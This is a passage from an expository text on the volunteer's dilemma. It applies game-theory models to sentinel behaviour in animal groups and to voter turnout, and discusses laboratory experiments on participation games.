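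Differences between animals don't always settle who guards. Archetti cited the Florida scrub jay as a species in which they do, with non-breeding helpers acting as sentinels. But when Beauchamp and Barve filmed these jays outside the breeding season for *Multiple Sentinels in a Cooperative Breeder Synchronize Rather Than Coordinate Gazing* (2023), about 70% of their recordings were of breeders, although a typical group had two breeders and two non-breeders.

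Beauchamp and Barve also tested how much a second sentinel adds. A jay can't see directly behind itself, so two sentinels would cover more ground by looking in different directions. Two birds looking independently would face the same way between 17% and 34% of the time, depending on how they were perched, but the jays did so 43% of the time. Each jay also turned its head less often than when it was alone. A second sentinel therefore helps, but less than it could, so assuming that one volunteer is enough is a fair approximation here.

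### One lookout or many eyes

In many species, each member of a flock feeds, raises its head now and then, and relies on the others to do the same, and no animal stands guard. *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups* (Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues, 2026) examines why some groups share the watching this way while others leave it to one or two sentinels. The answer it gives depends on how what an animal loses by watching increases as it watches more.

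In their model, animal i watches with intensity v_i, and S is the sum of everybody's watching. The animal's fitness is

f_i = b(S) − c(v_i)

If v is how often an animal scans and S is the sum of v across the group, the chance that at least one animal spots a predator is 1 − e^(−S). The whole group shares the benefit b, which rises with S and then levels off because the group can do no better than remove the threat. Each animal bears the cost c of its own scanning.

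In an open field, an animal loses little by glancing up once or twice but would starve if it watched all day, so each extra bit of watching harms it more than the last. Where there is a tree or a mound, the animal has to stop feeding and climb before it sees much, but it can then keep watching with almost no further loss.

Suppose two animals need a combined S of 2, which gives an 86% chance of spotting the predator. The formulas from Pilgrim and colleagues' simulations give the following total cost.

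| | One animal does all the watching | Each does half |
|---|---|---|
| Open field, c = e^v − 1 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Vantage point, c = 1 − e^(−v) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A cooperative group, whose members all act to maximise the group's average fitness, should therefore share the watching in the field and leave it to one animal on the mound. A selfish group ends up with the same pattern for another reason. An extra look benefits every animal equally, since all share b(S), but the fitness an animal loses by taking it depends on how much that animal already watches. In the field, the animal that already watches more loses more from an extra look, so it cuts back while the others do more, until all watch equally. On the mound, the animal already up there loses less from an extra look, so it watches more while the animals below stop watching.

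Pilgrim and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of groups of 4, 16 and 64. Cooperative groups always did at least as well as selfish ones. Both kinds of group would produce a lone sentinel wherever there is a good perch, so the pattern of watching can't show whether animals are cooperating.

In real animals, the cost of keeping watch may be S-shaped, because glancing around from the ground takes little effort and climbing takes much more. If so, a group should share the watching when danger is low and post a sentinel when danger is high. Florida scrub jays and pied babblers use sentinels more when the threat is greater, and meerkats on the ground watch less when a sentinel is in place. Not every species fits this pattern. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study of Arabian babblers that found no clear change in how the birds fed when a sentinel was on guard.

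In a model by Pilgrim and colleagues, sentinels take turns because their hunger changes. Each of four simulated animals has a store of energy that runs down over time and is refilled by varying amounts of food, and watching costs less to an animal with more energy. If each additional amount of watching adds less cost than the last, the best-fed animal stands guard until its energy is low, and then a better-fed one takes over, without any animal keeping track of turns. If each additional amount adds more cost than the last, all four keep watch at similar levels. Turn-taking on its own is therefore not evidence that animals are returning favours, as Bednekoff had also pointed out.

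Some meerkats do far more guard duty than others in their group, and hunger doesn't even out their turns. *Experience of the signaller explains the use of social versus personal information* reports that individual shares averaged 8.3% and ranged from 1% to 53%.

Sentinels are harder to explain through evolution, however. Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everybody follows it, selection works against any rare alternative. Pilgrim and colleagues found that shared watching passes this test but sentinel strategies don't, because a mutant that watches little can benefit from the sentinels' watching and spread. This is an evolutionary version of the difficulty that people on the street have in settling on one caller.

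Pilgrim and colleagues reply that meerkats and babblers don't inherit a fixed amount of watching. The animals adjust to danger and to what their companions are doing, so selection acts on the rule they follow. This seems right for meerkats. Others would free-ride on a meerkat with a gene for always guarding, but a meerkat that guards only when it is full and nobody else is on guard does so when it has the least to lose.

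The model also differs from Bednekoff's on whether sentinels make a sacrifice. It gives sentinels no extra safety, so a sentinel gets b(S) − c and the others get b(S), just as a volunteer gets U − K and the others get U. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that they left out safer positions. They expect the contrast between sentinels and shared watching to survive if these are added, but they haven't shown this. Their model explains where sentinels should appear, and Bednekoff's is the better guide to whether an animal loses by being a sentinel.

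### Do larger groups do worse?

Studies of vigilance usually support the prediction that each animal keeps watch less in a larger group. But larger groups tend to be better at detecting predators, which doesn't support the prediction that they fail more often.

Pilgrim and colleagues' model helps explain this. Take a group of selfish animals in an open field with the cost formula above, and suppose that an unwatchful animal would lose 10 units of fitness to predators. In equilibrium, each animal watches less as the group grows, but the chance that at least one spots a predator rises, from 78% in a pair to 85% in a group of five and 89% in a group of twenty. The less an animal watches, the less fitness it loses by taking one more glance, so a larger group can watch more in total. In the volunteer's dilemma, an animal loses either the whole of K or nothing, so adding animals doesn't reduce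 what each volunteer loses.

Guppies contradict even the first prediction. When these small tropical fish meet a possible predator, one or more may leave the shoal to inspect it. This is dangerous, but the whole shoal can use what the inspectors learn. Padget, Fawcett and Darden (2023), in *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test*, treated the decision to inspect as a volunteer's dilemma. They put groups of 5, 10 or 20 guppies in a shallow pool, raised a screen to reveal a clay model of a predatory fish moving slowly back and forth, and tracked each guppy on video for seven minutes.

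Each fish in a group of 20 made about seven more inspections than a fish in a group of 10, and about six more than a fish in a group of 5. The researchers had predicted fewer inspections per fish in larger groups. Fish in the largest groups also spent the least time hiding among plants.

Padget and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate for the comparison with groups of 10 and weak for the comparison with groups of 5. They tested 15 groups in total, and groups of 5 and 10 hardly differed. Group size also had no detectable effect on how close the fish went or on the share of time they spent inspecting. The safest conclusion is that guppies don't inspect less in larger groups.

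This result has several possible explanations. Inspecting parties were bigger in the larger groups, which may have made each trip less dangerous. Padget and colleagues point out that sharing a fixed cost among volunteers wouldn't be enough to explain the result. A cost that fell with the size of the whole group could explain it, but they think that unrealistic. A larger group is also more likely to include a few very bold fish, and others may simply follow them. These bold fish would resemble the let-me-do-it types who keep large human groups from failing, except that guppies swim in shoals, so others accompany a leader.

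The guppies may also have been playing a different game from the volunteer's dilemma. They kept inspecting the predator, but a fish would have little reason to go again a minute later if one look were enough to inform the whole group. Each trip may give the inspector something the others don't get, such as an earlier warning, or the information may go out of date as the predator moves. The experiment measured how often each fish went, so it can't show how often a whole group would leave a predator uninspected, which is the failure the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

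## Turnout in elections

Voting takes some time, and any benefit goes to everybody who wanted the same result. Whether that makes voting a volunteer's dilemma depends mainly on whether anyone votes the other way.

### When everyone wants the same result

Suppose the fifty households on the street can vote on whether the council should mend the street lamps, and all of them want it to. Mended lamps are worth 20 to each household, and going out to vote costs 1. If nobody votes, the council will toss a coin, which gives each household an average of 10. A single vote gives every household 20 for certain. U is the difference, 10, and the households face the same dilemma as in the power cut.

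The rule for what happens when nobody votes matters as much as the value of the lamps. If the council leaves the lamps broken in that case, U is 20, and a household that would lose 12 by voting is in a volunteer's dilemma. If the council tosses a coin instead, the same household is better off staying at home whatever its neighbours do.

Legislators can face a similar choice over a bill that needs many votes. Goeree and Holt take an example from the political scientist Peter Ordeshook, in which every legislator wants a pay rise but would rather not be seen voting for it. Suppose a council of five needs three votes for the rise, with U = 10 and K = 2. This is a threshold game, like moving the fallen tree. But if two members have already promised their votes, the other three face a volunteer's dilemma, since one more vote is enough. In its symmetric equilibrium, each votes yes 55% of the time,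 and the rise fails 9% of the time.

Goeree and Holt also cite a 1991 study by Cohen and Noll, who found that members of the majority coalition in the US Congress abstain from recorded votes more often than members of the minority. Cohen and Noll point out that such a vote can alienate constituents who disagree with it, and a member whose side has votes to spare can abstain more safely.

### Two supporters and an opponent

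In most elections voters disagree about which result they want, so the number of votes a side needs depends on how many its opponents cast. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, analysed this as a *participation game*. Each voter belongs to one of two teams and either votes for that team's candidate at a cost K or abstains. Teammates free-ride on one another while competing with the other team.

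Nöldeke and Peña (2015), in *The symmetric equilibria of symmetric voter participation games with complete information*, set out the payoffs when a coin toss settles ties. A vote matters only if it breaks a tie, which turns an even chance of winning into a win, or creates one, which turns a defeat into an even chance. Either change is worth half the value of winning, so this is again U. As in other threshold games, voters are willing to randomize between voting and abstaining when their chance of being pivotal equals K/U.

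Suppose Ann and Bob want the lamps repaired and Carol opposes the repair. Ann and Bob each vote with probability p, and Carol votes with probability s.

If Carol votes, Ann is pivotal whatever Bob does, because her vote either rescues a tie or turns a tie into a win. If Carol stays at home, Ann is pivotal only if Bob stays at home too, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Carol is pivotal unless Ann and Bob both vote. The two conditions are therefore

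s + (1 − s)(1 − p) = K/U for Ann and Bob, and

1 − p² = K/U for Carol.

They give p = √(1 − K/U) and s = 1 − p. The table uses U = 10.

| Cost of voting | Ann and Bob each vote | Carol votes | Ann and Bob each vote if Carol leaves town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| 3.6 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 5.1 | 70% | 30% | 49% |

The last column shows the ordinary two-player volunteer's dilemma. Ann and Bob vote more often when Carol opposes them, because she may cancel one of their votes and make the other necessary.

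Carol votes more often as voting becomes more costly. Ann and Bob are each tempted to leave voting to the other, so when the cost rises, they will vote only if they have a greater chance of being pivotal. In equilibrium, Carol's more frequent voting raises that chance. Total turnout falls in this example, but Palfrey and Rosenthal found that it can rise with the cost in other cases.

### Elections in which nearly everyone votes

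Suppose a thousand people support each side. If everybody else votes, anybody who stays at home turns a tie into a defeat for their side, losing U to save K. Universal turnout is therefore an equilibrium whenever K is below U, however large the electorate. It is also wasteful, since a coin toss decides the result, just as it would if nobody voted.

Nöldeke and Peña proved that sufficiently large, equal teams also have exactly two equilibria in which everyone votes with the same probability, one with low turnout and one with high. The two probabilities add up to 1. In an example from Goeree and Holt, with six voters on each side and a cost ratio of 0.8, the probabilities are 5% and 95%. As the teams grow, the low probability approaches 0 and the high one approaches 1.

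Turnout can be high even when the sides are unequal. If 5,000 people support a proposal and 1,000 oppose it, 4,000 supporters can stay at home while the other 1,000 play the high-turnout equilibrium against the opponents. Almost 2,000 people vote, and the result is close although five people in six want the proposal. Palfrey and Rosenthal found such equilibria, with turnout about twice the size of the minority, even when the cost of voting was more than a third of the value of winning. They warned that the split of votes is a biased guide to what the electorate wants, because members of a majority have more reason to free-ride.

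These equilibria depend on voters knowing a great deal about one another. When Palfrey and Rosenthal made each voter's cost private in 1985, high turnout disappeared from large electorates. Suppose a million people support each side and 99% are expected to vote. The number of abstainers on each side varies by chance, and the probability that the other votes are tied, or that one's own side is exactly one vote behind, is only about 1 in 175. Anybody whose K is more than about 0.6% of U is better off staying at home. Unless nearly everyone's cost is that low, turnout falls below 99%, the gap between the sides becomes harder to predict, and still more people are better off staying at home. Turnout can settle only when most people abstain.

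Opinion polls reduce this uncertainty. Großer and Schram (2008) found in the laboratory that turnout was higher when voters saw polls showing each candidate's support, and very high when the polls showed equal support. Subjects were relatively badly off in those elections because so many paid to vote and their votes largely cancelled out.

### The paradox of voting

Suppose a million people will vote, and a citizen thinks the lead among the other voters is equally likely to be anything from 20,000 votes for one side to 20,000 for the other. The chance that one more vote makes or breaks a tie is then about 1 in 20,000. If voting takes half an hour that the citizen values at £10, U must be at least £200,000 for voting to be worthwhile, so winning must be worth at least £400,000 to the citizen. Few people stand to gain so much from an election, yet millions vote. This is the *paradox of voting*,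 which the political scientist Morris Fiorina called "the paradox that ate rational choice theory".

Palfrey (2005), in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*, objects to the common claim that a rational person would not vote because a single vote never matters. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would vote, and any one person could then decide the election by voting. Zero turnout is therefore not an equilibrium, just as it is not an equilibrium for nobody to report the power cut.

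This objection shows only that somebody should vote. When few people vote, the chance of being pivotal depends on the total number of votes and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. If the two sides are equal in size and U is a hundred times K, the chance of being pivotal in the low-turnout equilibrium is 1 in 100. That means about 6,400 people vote, whether the electorate is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. The number of volunteers in a power cut also levels off as the street gets longer, but at a handful of people. Real turnout is usually a large share of the electorate rather than a fixed number of people.

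### Why people might vote anyway

The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed in 1968 that people also get something from the act of voting itself. In their account, a citizen votes if

(chance of being pivotal) × U + D ≥ K

where D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty. If D is larger than K, voting is the dominant strategy, and the citizen is no more in a volunteer's dilemma than a neighbour who enjoys ringing the electricity company. Duty does matter to many people. Feddersen and Sandroni (2002), in *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, quote André Blais's conclusion that a sense of duty leads many citizens to vote in almost every election.

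Duty (D) alone doesn't fully explain turnout, however. If it did, turnout wouldn't depend on how close an election was, yet Blais found that the two are related. Riker and Ordeshook themselves found that small increases in the burden of voting can noticeably reduce turnout. People seem to respond to the stakes as though their vote might decide the result, even when it almost certainly won't.

Feddersen and Sandroni explain this by changing what duty requires. Each citizen asks which rule would be best if everyone who shares their preference followed it, given what the other side is doing. A good rule raises the chance of winning without having more people vote than necessary, so under it those with low voting costs vote and the rest stay at home. Some citizens, whom they call ethical, get a payoff D for doing their part, and do it if it costs them less than D. If a hundred people are sure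 to vote against a proposal that a thousand support, the best rule might have the 150 supporters with the lowest costs vote. An ethical supporter outside the 150 would then do their part by staying at home.

This is the best common rule from the power cut, except that each side chooses its rule against an opponent and ethical people want to follow it. They are therefore not tempted to free-ride, which was the problem in Hofstadter's version. The theory predicts high turnout in a close contest even though no single vote matters. It also predicts that the minority votes at a higher rate than the majority, and that turnout falls towards zero as the minority vanishes, since a side without opponents needs hardly any votes. Its weak point is D, because it explains whom duty sends to the polls but assumes that enough people care about doing their part.

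Altruism is another possible explanation for why people vote. Suppose a citizen believes that the better candidate is worth £200 to each of two million people, and cares about a stranger's pound a thousandth as much as their own. That adds £400,000 to the value of winning, exactly what the citizen in the earlier example needed. This works in large electorates because the number of people who benefit grows as the chance of being pivotal shrinks. It doesn't explain why people vote when the result is a foregone conclusion, since the chance of being pivotal can then be so small that no plausible concern for others makes up for it. Feddersen and Sandroni object that altruism also fails when all voters prefer the same candidate, because one vote is then enough to elect that candidate and an altruist has no reason to cast a second.

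People may also misjudge their chance of being pivotal. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) calls the prediction of negligible turnout unrealistic and assumes that voters act on how pivotal they think they are. Hillenbrand's online workers made this kind of error when they underestimated how likely a colleague was to volunteer. But a citizen would have to overestimate their chance of being pivotal by a far larger factor to vote for this reason in a national election.

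Finally, voters may choose noisily, as in quantal response equilibrium, so that some vote even when it isn't worthwhile. Goeree and Holt apply this to an experiment by Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans with six voters on each side, which had the equilibria of 5% and 95% mentioned above. Turnout began between 30% and 50% and settled between 20% and 30%. Noisy choice can explain these rates, unlike the exact equilibria. But noise can't by itself explain a turnout of 60% or 70% in a large election, because a person who usually picks the better option votes less than half the time when voting isn't worthwhile.

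### Levine and Palfrey's elections

Palfrey thought the data from Schram and Sonnemans's experiment were almost useless for studying the effect of electorate size, because subjects facing several equilibria could not tell which one to expect. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, therefore designed elections with only one equilibrium. A computer divided students into two sides, and each student drew a private cost of voting between 0 and 55 points, all equally likely. Winners got 105 points, losers 5 and everyone 55 after a tie, so U was 50.

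The table gives the results of 1,500 such elections, which Merlo and Palfrey (2013) report in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, next to the turnout in the exact equilibrium.

| Sizes of the two sides | Smaller side: equilibrium | Smaller side: observed | Larger side: equilibrium | Larger side: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 41% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
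| 4 and 5 | 46% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 9 and 18 | 27% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 13 and 14 | 30% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| 17 and 34 | 21% | 33% | 17% | 27% |
| 25 and 26 | 24% | 39% | 24% | 36% |

Levine and Palfrey found all three patterns the theory predicts. Turnout was lower in larger electorates, higher when the sides were nearly equal, and higher on the smaller side. Political scientists call the last pattern the *underdog effect*. It results from free-riding, because members of the larger side have more teammates to rely on.

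The theory predicted the sizes of these effects less accurately. In the closest elections, equilibrium turnout on the smaller side halves as the electorate grows from 9 to 51, but observed turnout fell only from 48% to 39%. Like subjects in volunteer's dilemma experiments, the students held back less in large groups than equilibrium predicts. In the smallest elections, which had two voters against one, like Ann and Bob against Carol, turnout was lower than predicted. In equilibrium, each member of the pair votes 64% of the time and the lone opponent 54%. *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game* (Kuo and Wang, 2013) found that the opponents voted slightly more often than that, and the pairs much less often.

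Noise in the students' choices explains both errors, since it pulls turnout towards 50% from above or below. Merlo and Palfrey's estimate of that noise implies that about a quarter of the students would have voted even with no chance of affecting the result. It is unclear whether the same would hold for adults deciding whether to queue at a polling station, because a mistake lost the students only a few points.

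Merlo and Palfrey used these elections to compare the explanations. They fitted four models, each with some noise, to the students' choices and estimated the highest possible cost of voting as if it were unknown. Its true value was 0.55 of the value of winning. All four models reproduced the turnout rates almost equally well, but their cost estimates differed. The estimate was 0.57 for the model in which people vote only to affect the result, 0.59 for the altruistic model and 0.84 for a model with a fixed benefit like Riker and Ordeshook's D. For the ethical model it was 5.9, more than ten times the true value. That model predicts that nearly everybody would vote at the true costs, so it could fit the data only if voting was extremely costly.

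That is good evidence against ethical voting among these students, but they had little reason to feel loyal to a side that a computer had just picked for them. Evidence from real elections favors ethical voting. Merlo and Palfrey describe studies by Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro of local referendums on alcohol sales in Texas. A model of voters who hope to be pivotal predicted turnout well but made the results closer than they were. An ethical model reproduced most features of the same referendums. People may well do their part for a cause they believe in but not for a side assigned to them in a laboratory.

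Later experiments complicate the underdog effect. Kuo and Wang repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taipei, who had to state in advance the highest cost they would pay to vote. Turnout was above equilibrium on both sides. In elections of four against five, 59% of the smaller side and 52% of the larger side voted, compared with 46% and 45% in equilibrium. Students reacted strongly to past rounds in which a vote had been pivotal, as people who vote to affect the result would. They also seemed to enjoy an upset. Kuo and Wang estimate that winning on the smaller side was worth about 17 points to a student on top of the prize.

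*Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024) reports an experiment in which the electorate was split into three groups whose results were then combined. The leading side voted more than theory predicts and the trailing side voted less. Which side votes more than predicted seems to depend on the setting, so it would be unwise to infer a general taste for backing the underdog from Kuo and Wang's result.

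### A volunteer's dilemma on each side

If the other side's votes are taken as given, supporters of one side in an election face the incentives of a threshold game. These become the incentives of a volunteer's dilemma when the side is one vote short and several supporters have yet to decide. The game therefore explains why supporters leave voting to one another, why each is less likely to vote in a larger electorate, and why a majority turns out at a lower rate than a minority. Palfrey and Pogorelskiy (*Communication Among Voters Benefits the Majority Party*, 2017) found that the majority party benefits when voters can talk before choosing whether to vote. A likely reason is that the larger side has the bigger free-riding problem, so it gains more from talking.

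Unlike an election, the volunteer's dilemma has no opposing side. In a power cut, one call is enough, but in an election a second vote may be needed because somebody on the other side has voted too. This is why turnout rises when a contest is close, and why universal turnout can be an equilibrium, which universal volunteering never is. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses if nobody acts, but if one side in an election stays at home, the other side wins, so free-riding affects who benefits more than whether anyone does.

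The rule for counting votes can make elections less like the volunteer's dilemma. Under proportional power sharing, each vote raises a party's share, so a vote still has an effect when the party is well ahead. Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey predict in *Turnout and Power Sharing* that turnout will be higher under winner-take-all rules when the parties are about equal, and higher under power sharing when one is clearly weaker. The results of their laboratory elections broadly matched these predictions.

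The game also assumes that voters decide alone, but parties spend heavily on getting them to the polls. David Levine and César Martinelli, in *Razor-Thin Mass Elections with High Turnout* (2024), argue that traditional voting models don't fully explain how often mass elections are both very close and well attended. In their model, parties compete by offering voters incentives to turn out. A party may prefer a close race because supporters who think they could be pivotal need less persuading, and the smaller party often has a strong reason to make the race close.
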